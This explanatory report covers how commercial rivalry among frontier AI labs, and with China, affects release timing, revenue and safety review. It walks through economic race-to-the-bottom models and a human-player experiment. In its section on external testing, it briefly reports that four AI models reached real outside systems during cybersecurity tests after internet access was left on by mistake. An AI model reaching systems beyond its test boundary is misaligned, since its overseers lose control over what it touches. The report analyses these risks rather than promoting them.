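# How competition among frontier AI labs, and with China, shapes their products and safety review

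## The companies, what they compete for, and how a model reaches release

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several Chinese developers are some months behind. All these companies' models can be used for much the same work, from answering questions to writing software, and a customer who is unhappy with one can try another.

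This rivalry affects when a lab releases a model, how many kinds of product it sells, and how long it checks a model for danger before release. A lab that releases before a rival may gain extra profit or market share, which economists call a first-mover advantage. The common fear is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its precautions because the others might, until all are less careful than any of them would prefer. One proposed remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of model capability, alone or with others. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to do this. Two months later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

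### The companies and their money

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and funds itself through sales and investment. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in about $10 billion and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to press accounts of an investor presentation cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic, which seven co-founders started in 2021, sells the Claude models and funds itself the same way. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), a report on the company's amended filing to the US securities regulator, puts its revenue for that quarter at $16.96 billion and its operating loss at $567 million.

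Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta builds its models alongside Facebook and Instagram. Both can pay for AI with advertising profits. Anthropic told investors that it gets "substantially all of our revenue" from AI tools, so it cannot do the same. Google and Meta were still seeking outside funding for data centres in late 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok chatbot, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its stock market listing in June 2026, a record that Anthropic then broke, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

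The Chinese developers differ in funding too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its online retail and cloud computing businesses. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, relies on outside investors. All three have released open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and modify the models. Yeni Şafak, citing an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, reported that open models were about four months behind closed ones. It also reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

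### What they compete for

PYMNTS reported that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies a total near 1.2 billion, most of whom pay nothing. OpenAI began showing them advertisements in 2026, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that advertising revenue briefly reached an annualised $3 billion on Cyber Monday. She also said she did not want to oversell a single day, Gupta noted in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

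Business customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, up from 30% in earlier periods, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each, up from about 950 a year earlier. Most of its growth comes from customers who pay by use. Usage-based revenue rose by $24.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while subscription revenue rose by $6.5 billion (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). Customers who pay by use can send their next request to a rival without cancelling anything, so a better or cheaper model elsewhere can hurt sales quickly. The companies also compete on price. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September, after OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July.

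The labs also hire from the same pool of researchers and engineers. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in a year, to roughly 5,300. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) repeats Business Insider's count of 14 executive departures from OpenAI in 2026 by late August, but the count does not establish that rivals recruited any of those executives.

The companies also compete for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used for training, research and serving customers. Chips running a long safety test cannot serve paying customers at the same time. A News reported that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

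Some of the suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic's shares and Google around 13%. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's investors, customers, distributors and competitors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlighted a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing or access to capacity.

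### Run rates and stock market listings

Finally, labs compete for investors' money. The number they most often show investors is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not audited annual revenue. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal text in Hindustan Times. The figures can be badly wrong. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for an OpenAI figure of nearly $70 billion. Friar later put the company's run rate at the end of September close to $50 billion.

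| Company | Run rate | Date | Origin of the figure | Unnamed sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 31 October 2026 | Company filings, in Mint | No |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion | End of November 2026 | People familiar with the matter, in Hindustan Times | Yes |
| OpenAI | Close to $50 billion | End of September 2026 | Sarah Friar, in an interview | No |

Part of the gap in reported revenue between Anthropic and OpenAI comes from different accounting methods. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, as the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explained.

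Both companies announced in early June 2026 that they had filed draft papers for a stock market listing. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The shares closed that day at $97.17. They later fell below the offering price, then rose to 45% above it.

OpenAI has not gone public. *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reported in September that the company had ruled out a 2026 offering and said safety was its priority. Yeni Şafak gave a more commercial reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. Both reasons may be true, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It had meanwhile cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and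 the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investor interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### How short a lead lasts

No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has kept the market lead for long, according to Yeni Şafak. Daily Sabah reported in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks. That autumn, the commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and GPT-6.2 followed eight weeks later.

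Anthropic's accounts show that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, so its sales depend heavily on new releases.

A new model doesn't necessarily increase a lab's revenue. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, but its run rate then stayed flat through October and November. People familiar with the matter attributed this largely to the weak debut of GPT-6.2. The dates fit that explanation poorly, because GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November and was on sale for only two of those roughly nine weeks. A billing error at launch also undercharged many GPT-6.2 users.

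### From training to release

A model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict text and other data from an enormous number of examples. In post-training, developers use further examples and rewards to make the model follow instructions and finish tasks. A lab can cut this work short to meet a launch date, but a half-trained model sells badly, which hurts the lab immediately. Labs sometimes postpone pre-training. Anthropic delayed it by more than a month for a new base model to guard better against theft of its parameters, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

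Internal testing comes next and partly overlaps with training. Staff measure the model's abilities and check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or act against its instructions. These tests are easy to shorten, but a model can look weaker than it is when testers give it poor tools or too few attempts, and discovering this takes several rounds. Developers may also keep changing the model after the main tests, in which case someone has to decide whether the earlier results still hold.

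Companies also usually start using a model internally before they release it. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so a flawed model can do harm, or shape its successor, before any customer sees it. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, dismissed the rule because only Anthropic polices it.

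External testing means evaluation by people outside the lab, usually before release. Government institutes and non-profit groups do much of it. They need a nearly finished model, and the lab decides when they get it and for how long. If training ends late and the launch date is already fixed, they have less time to test. Deadlines affect this stage the most, although the time allowed varies a good deal. The tests also need careful preparation. In one set of cybersecurity tests, a third-party partner left internet access on by mistake, and four Anthropic models reached real outside systems. The published account does not give haste as a cause.

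Outside reviewers can also assess how fast a company is developing AI, rather than a single model. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted much of the report, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

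Once it has the results, the lab decides whether to release the model under its safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards they require. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough, and that it cannot guarantee it will identify every capability it should restrict. A deadline can tip a doubtful case towards release even though the lab still goes through this step, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that influence.

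The lab then publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A hurried lab can publish a card with little detail, or publish it after releasing the model. Rivals, researchers and journalists can see from the card what the lab checked, so they can at least point out publicly that a test is missing.

Finally, the lab chooses who gets access. Limited access opens a model to selected customers or testers, and general access opens it to anyone who signs up or pays. Limited access lets a company announce a model on time while it continues working on the safeguards, or hold back a dangerous model for longer. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible because the developer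 cannot recall parameters that others have already downloaded.

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is weaker evidence about competition than it looks, because companies list in a prospectus whatever might go wrong. Anthropic also attributed the risk to AI speeding up AI research, which would leave less time for testing even at a lab with no rivals.

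### Three pressures on a release

A rival's launch is the most visible pressure to release a model. On 19 September 2026, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three days later. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so a release then could both counter OpenAI and impress investors. The report gives a motive for a launch, but it doesn't show that Anthropic released the model earlier than it otherwise would have.

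Anthropic and OpenAI would need revenue and capital regardless of any particular launch by a rival. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use, while many of its computing costs are fixed, so those costs stay the same in a slow quarter. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to prospectus figures quoted by Zvi, and OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion three months later. But both companies have computing commitments several times as large, which they can meet only if they keep growing.

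Anthropic's new shareholders cannot on their own vote to make the company move faster. Its founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors can influence the company mainly through the share price and the terms of its next fundraising.

The national contest with China is separate from ordinary commercial rivalry, such as Moonshot winning a customer from Anthropic with a lower price. It rests on the belief that the country ahead in AI will gain military and economic power, and that an American slowdown would therefore do more damage than any company's lost sales. The contest affects the labs through government policy, and the labs themselves cite it when they argue against stopping alone. In June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic suggested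 international coordination that could slow the whole industry, including Chinese developers. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic's version would suspend development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead.

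## Why competition can reward speed over safety

A lab may want to test a model thoroughly but cut the tests short because it expects its rivals to cut theirs. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, can explain this through the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than some other outcome would. A race to the bottom is an equilibrium of this kind, because a company that took more care alone would lose to its rivals.

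Economists and philosophers have built several models of such races in AI. The models differ mainly in whether companies choose how many precautions to take, when to release a product, or how to divide a budget between speed and safety.

### A race with a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In the model, each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Adding precautions therefore sets a team back as much as an equal loss of capability would.

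The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Enmity is a number for how much a team minds losing, ranging from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

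If every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team's safety level in equilibrium equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the leader is 0.2 ahead and the enmity is 0.5, its safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

The leader can't choose a safety level above 0.4 because the second team would overtake it. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could overcome the 0.2 lead by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would take the risk. If the leader chose 0.4, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win. That would be worth slightly less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it would get by letting the leader win.

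A closer race is more dangerous. If the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Doubling the enmity from 0.5 to 1 while the lead stays at 0.2 has the same effect. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety.

The model sets the size of the lead at random. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

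| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Every team knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. When the teams know where they stand, the danger rises because the leader is usually less far ahead. Its average lead is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. When they know nothing, each team is less likely to win, so the harm it can expect from skipping precautions falls while the gain stays the same.

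Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find, as the last two columns show, that the race is more dangerous when teams know more. In 2013, they thought real AI researchers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's labs are closer to the more dangerous case, because they publish test scores and release models every few weeks, so each has a fair idea of where the others stand.

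Although more teams generally increase the danger, they can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in determining who wins. In that situation, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

### Two firms deciding when to release

AI labs sell one model after another in a shared market, rather than running a single race to a finish line. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this situation with two identical firms, each of which has an AI product and decides whether to release it now or wait one period.

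A firm selling a safe product earns 1 per period if it is alone in the market, or half that if both firms are selling. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe as soon as a firm releases it. The firm then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. If both firms are selling, each pays half as much for an unsafe product as it would alone.

Three features of the model determine when firms release:

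- *First-mover advantage* takes the form of market share. If a firm releases alone and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives.
- *Correlated risk* means that the two products tend to be safe or unsafe together, because developers build them with similar methods. If the correlation is perfect, one firm's release also reveals whether the other firm's product is safe.
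- *Beta testing* is trial use before general release. A firm that waits can test its product in the meantime. The test never condemns a safe product, but it may miss an unsafe one.

A numerical case shows how these features can produce a race to the bottom. Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, with perfect correlation and perfect testing. A catastrophe costs a firm 4.5 if it has the market to itself. A firm that releases first keeps 75% of the market afterwards, and profits in the two periods count equally. The model's formulas then give these expected profits for one of the firms:

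| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Firm waits | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If both firms wait, testing catches any danger. The products have an 80% chance of being safe, in which case each firm earns 0.5 in the second period, so each expects 0.40. If both release early, each has an 80% chance of earning 0.5 twice and a 20% chance of paying 2.25, so each expects 0.35. A firm that releases early alone has an 80% chance of earning 1 and then 0.75, and a 20% chance of paying 4.5, so it expects 0.50, while its late rival expects 0.20.

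Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, releasing early is worth 0.50 and waiting is worth 0.40. If the rival releases early, releasing early is worth 0.35 and waiting is worth 0.20. Both firms therefore release early and get 0.35 each, although each would have got 0.40 if both had waited. The public also faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe that testing would have prevented.

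The result depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. Suppose the firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market instead of 75%. If its rival waits, a firm gets 0.38 from releasing and 0.40 from waiting. If its rival releases, it gets 0.35 from releasing and 0.32 from waiting. Each firm does best by matching the other, so both may wait or both may rush. Choi and colleagues call the rush a race driven by fear of missing out. At 55%, both firms wait.

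A race is also more likely when the firms' products are more similar. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so the firms will probably have to share the market later, which makes a head start more valuable.

Better testing makes waiting safer, but when the risks are perfectly correlated, a race to the bottom in this sense occurs only if testing is fairly good. With poor tests, the firms would learn so little by waiting that releasing early could be their best joint plan.

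The same model can produce the opposite result, in which both firms hold back to learn from each other. This happens, for example, if the risk is still 20% and the correlation still perfect, but the test misses one unsafe product in five, a catastrophe carries a loss of 6, and a first mover keeps only 55% of the market. Each firm then expects 0.20 if both release early and about 0.18 if both wait. If only one releases early, it expects 0.04, while its rival watches what happens and expects 0.36. Waiting is therefore better for each firm whatever the other does, so neither releases early, even though both would expect slightly more if they released together.

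Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", meaning less entry than would maximize the firms' combined profits. They show that if the harm to society is large enough, and the two periods count about equally, the public is best off when both firms wait. A lab that holds back only to see what happens to its rival may therefore still benefit the public.

The paper contains no data on actual releases, so it can't show how often labs rush or wait to learn. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm. This assumption fits a model on a company's own servers much better than an open-weight one.

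### Dividing resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects the way they use their money and computing power. AGI means systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work slows it down but lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's term for a catastrophe that strikes everyone.

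One paper found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety towards speed. A simple contest, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, helps to explain why. If two firms each spend 10 on speed, one that raises its spending to 11 increases its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. If ten firms each spend 2, one that raises its spending to 3 increases its chance from 10% to 14.3%. The small firm gains more because its extra spending mostly dilutes other firms' spending, while half of the spending that the large firm dilutes is its own.

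The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of firms. Once that number passes what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size, the risk is high enough that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to lose rather than benefit, but the firms keep racing anyway.

A firm can rationally enter a race it would prefer nobody ran, because a catastrophe also harms firms that stay out. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, the expected value of winning is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while another builds it faces the same 40% risk with no prize, for an expected value of −8. If the firm expects the race to go ahead regardless, it does better to enter and try to win.

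UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggested this may be why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. This would explain their behaviour, but so would ambition or a sincere belief that their own lab would be the safest winner.

When each firm gets more resources, such as more chips, AGI always arrives sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical market size, they can spend some of the extra resources on safety, and the risk of catastrophe once someone reaches AGI falls, but above that size the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small group of labs less safe, even though it would slow them down.

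*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity, and everyone is destroyed if the activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. This is likely because a player with many rivals gives up only a small chance of winning by holding back.

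In all the models, competition can make developers take more risk than they would if they acted together. The models differ on whether a sixth lab is worse than a fifth, because the result depends on what the labs know, whether they share a fixed pool of resources, and how one lab's risk adds to another's. Other models cover when firms stop racing. In one by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high.

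### An experiment with human players

People may not behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. If both chose Safe, each earned 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players couldn't plan for a known last round. Games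 lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who had moved further by the end won 100 units of experimental money, or half that in a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

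Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit their results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10% condition later.

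The clearest other pattern in the data was that players took more risk after their rival had. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with the player's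 lead.

These patterns need a new experiment to confirm them, because researchers who search their data after their original hypotheses fail are more likely to find patterns that arose by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han also acknowledge that they can't treat a rival's last move as the cause of a player's next one, since both depend on what happened earlier in the game.

The experiment can't show how much risk competition adds, because every participant had a rival. The rules also made Unsafe play attractive from the start, since two Unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two Safe ones. Only the player who took the risks could suffer a setback, whereas a dangerous AI model could also harm rivals and the public. The results make it more plausible that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but online volunteers playing for small sums are in a very different position from a lab's board.

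### Whether safety really costs speed

All three models assume that a company must give up some speed to be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* builds this trade-off into the score, Choi and colleagues make a careful firm wait for a period, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have safety and speed draw on the same resources.

Safety work takes time and computing power away from development, which some writers call the alignment tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that participants in the US-China race are keeping this tax as low as they can, and it cites the closure of safety teams at major labs. The closures are weak evidence, because a company may close a team and move its members elsewhere, or close it after an internal dispute, and neither would show that a rival forced the decision.

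Some safety work also makes a product better. Customers want a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts, and doesn't leak their data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should lead firms to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, a precaution that improves the product just enough to offset the delay it causes leaves the team's score unchanged, so the team has no reason to skip it.

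Other safety work gives customers almost no benefit. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes staff, chips and sometimes weeks, and most buyers will never notice whether the lab did it. The models fit this kind of work much better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also concludes that firms neglect catastrophic risks, and it cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports fit the theory, but pressure from a lab's own investors or an announced launch date can also make it rush.

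Competition may improve everyday reliability while pushing labs to shorten their checks for rare disasters. A lab's total safety spending could rise even as those checks got shorter.

### Whether the winner takes most

A first-mover advantage has to last to justify much risk. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why it might. More users give a company more data to improve its model, and a better model can help it write code and do research, so it can build the next one faster. Customers may also find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits and connects to their other software. And training costs are rising so fast that the market may support fewer and fewer companies.

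Some of these reasons are open to doubt. Choi and colleagues cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data gives a weaker advantage when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping. Leads are also short and switching is easy in the 2026 market, so the first company seems unlikely to keep its customers.

Anthropic's dependence on its latest models suggests that a lab is rewarded for having a new model, not necessarily for releasing it first. Such a lab faces constant pressure to release something, but it loses less if any one model is a few weeks late, since the next release gives it another chance. In the numerical case from Choi and colleagues, both firms waited when the first mover kept only 55% of the market.

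Lab leaders' beliefs about the future may matter more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies' leaders are basically rational and think that winning the race to AGI will practically decide humanity's fate. Someone who believes this will value even a short lead highly, whatever happens to market share this year. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, such a person has an enmity close to 1, at least towards a rival they distrust, meaning they see that rival's win as almost as bad as an AI disaster.

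Financial ties between the companies, however, should lower enmity, because the loser of the race would still receive something. Google owns shares in Anthropic and profits when it does well, and SpaceXAI earns money by selling Anthropic computing power. It is hard to say whether owning shares in a rival outweighs a belief about the fate of humanity, and nobody has measured the enmity of a real lab.

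### Whether the labs are alike

In the numerical cases above, every company has the same attitude to danger. Choi and colleagues recognise that real labs differ, and describe Anthropic as strongly committed to safety. They add that Mrinank Sharma, a former Anthropic safety researcher, reported persistent pressure to give safety a lower priority, and they quote his February 2026 resignation letter, in which he wrote of "pressures to set aside what matters most". The quoted passage doesn't mention rivals, so it is poor evidence that competition caused the pressure.

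One careful company may not be enough to slow a race. In Polborn's model, all players end up at the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, a firm can give its rivals a reason to slow down by convincing them that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety.

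### Liability and customers

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can make an early release less attractive. In the numerical example above, a catastrophe cost a firm with the whole market 4.5. If the cost were below 4, the two firms would do best to release early even if they were cooperating. Between 4 and 5, both release early and end up worse off than if both had waited. Between 5 and 6, they may both release early or both wait. Above 6, both wait, even though a firm that released first would still get 75% of the market.

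A company that pays for all the harm its product does, but collects only part of the benefit, will be too cautious. Choi and colleagues calculate that a single firm's timing matches the public interest when the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the total benefit, counting both its profit and its customers' gains. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for a third of the harm.

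Under this calculation, two firms' joint interest matches the public's, but each can still gain by getting ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend measures that weaken the first-mover advantage or make AI systems less alike, such as public support for open-weight models and academic research. They also accept that governments may have to regulate premature releases directly.

Legal liability is also limited as a deterrent to very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Beyond that point, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Anthropic's cash reserves would cover most lawsuits, but not the damage from an engineered pandemic.

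Customers can punish a lab for poor reliability without going to court. A business can find out within days whether a model writes working code, and switch to a competitor if it doesn't. The business has no similar way to find out whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, and most of the people harmed by that weapon would not be the lab's customers.

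## How rivals' launches affect release dates

In economic models of racing, a firm may release a product early because it expects a rival to do the same. Two launches in the same week don't show that this happened, since both companies may have kept to their own plans. Better evidence would be that a lab moved a planned release date because of a competitor. Labs seldom publish their planned dates, so outsiders rely mostly on unnamed sources and the order of companies' announcements.

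### How often the labs release models

Daily Sabah's June estimate of a new model every four to six weeks covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. For September, NDTV counted at least 10 to 12 launches or updates from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta together, including variants of the same model.

*एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 44 models released since the start of the year: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Twelve of the 44 came out between 7 October and 18 November, a rate of two a week, up from about 0.8 a week earlier in the year. The count leaves out SpaceXAI, and the newspaper gives no source for it.

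These totals depend heavily on what counts as a model and when it counts as launched. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but Amar Ujala includes it in the October–November total. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as separate launches, but they are the same model with different safeguards, as FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026) explained.

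Counting launch dates gives a steadier measure. OpenAI often releases several models together, so its 14 models came out on nine or ten dates. That is about one launch every five weeks over the year, in line with the June estimate. But five of those launches fell between 3 September and 17 November, so OpenAI did speed up in the autumn.

### Launches that came close together

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, as Ropek reported in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (2026). In April, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that the two companies' launches were a week apart. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes* described planned launches on consecutive days in July.

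Launches were closer together in the autumn. Four companies launched models within 72 hours at the start of September, according to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI again launched models on the same day, as Schoon reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol & Luna both launch today* (2026). On 9 November, Meta introduced a small model on the day Anthropic released its new flagship, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

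| Dates in 2026 | Launches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic); GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Ropek |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), a week after Anthropic's latest model | Axios |
| Early July | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI), planned for Wednesday; GPT-5.6 (OpenAI), planned for Thursday | Asianet Newsable |
| 1–3 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic); Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google); Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta); GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | The CODEW |
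| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic); GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | Schoon |
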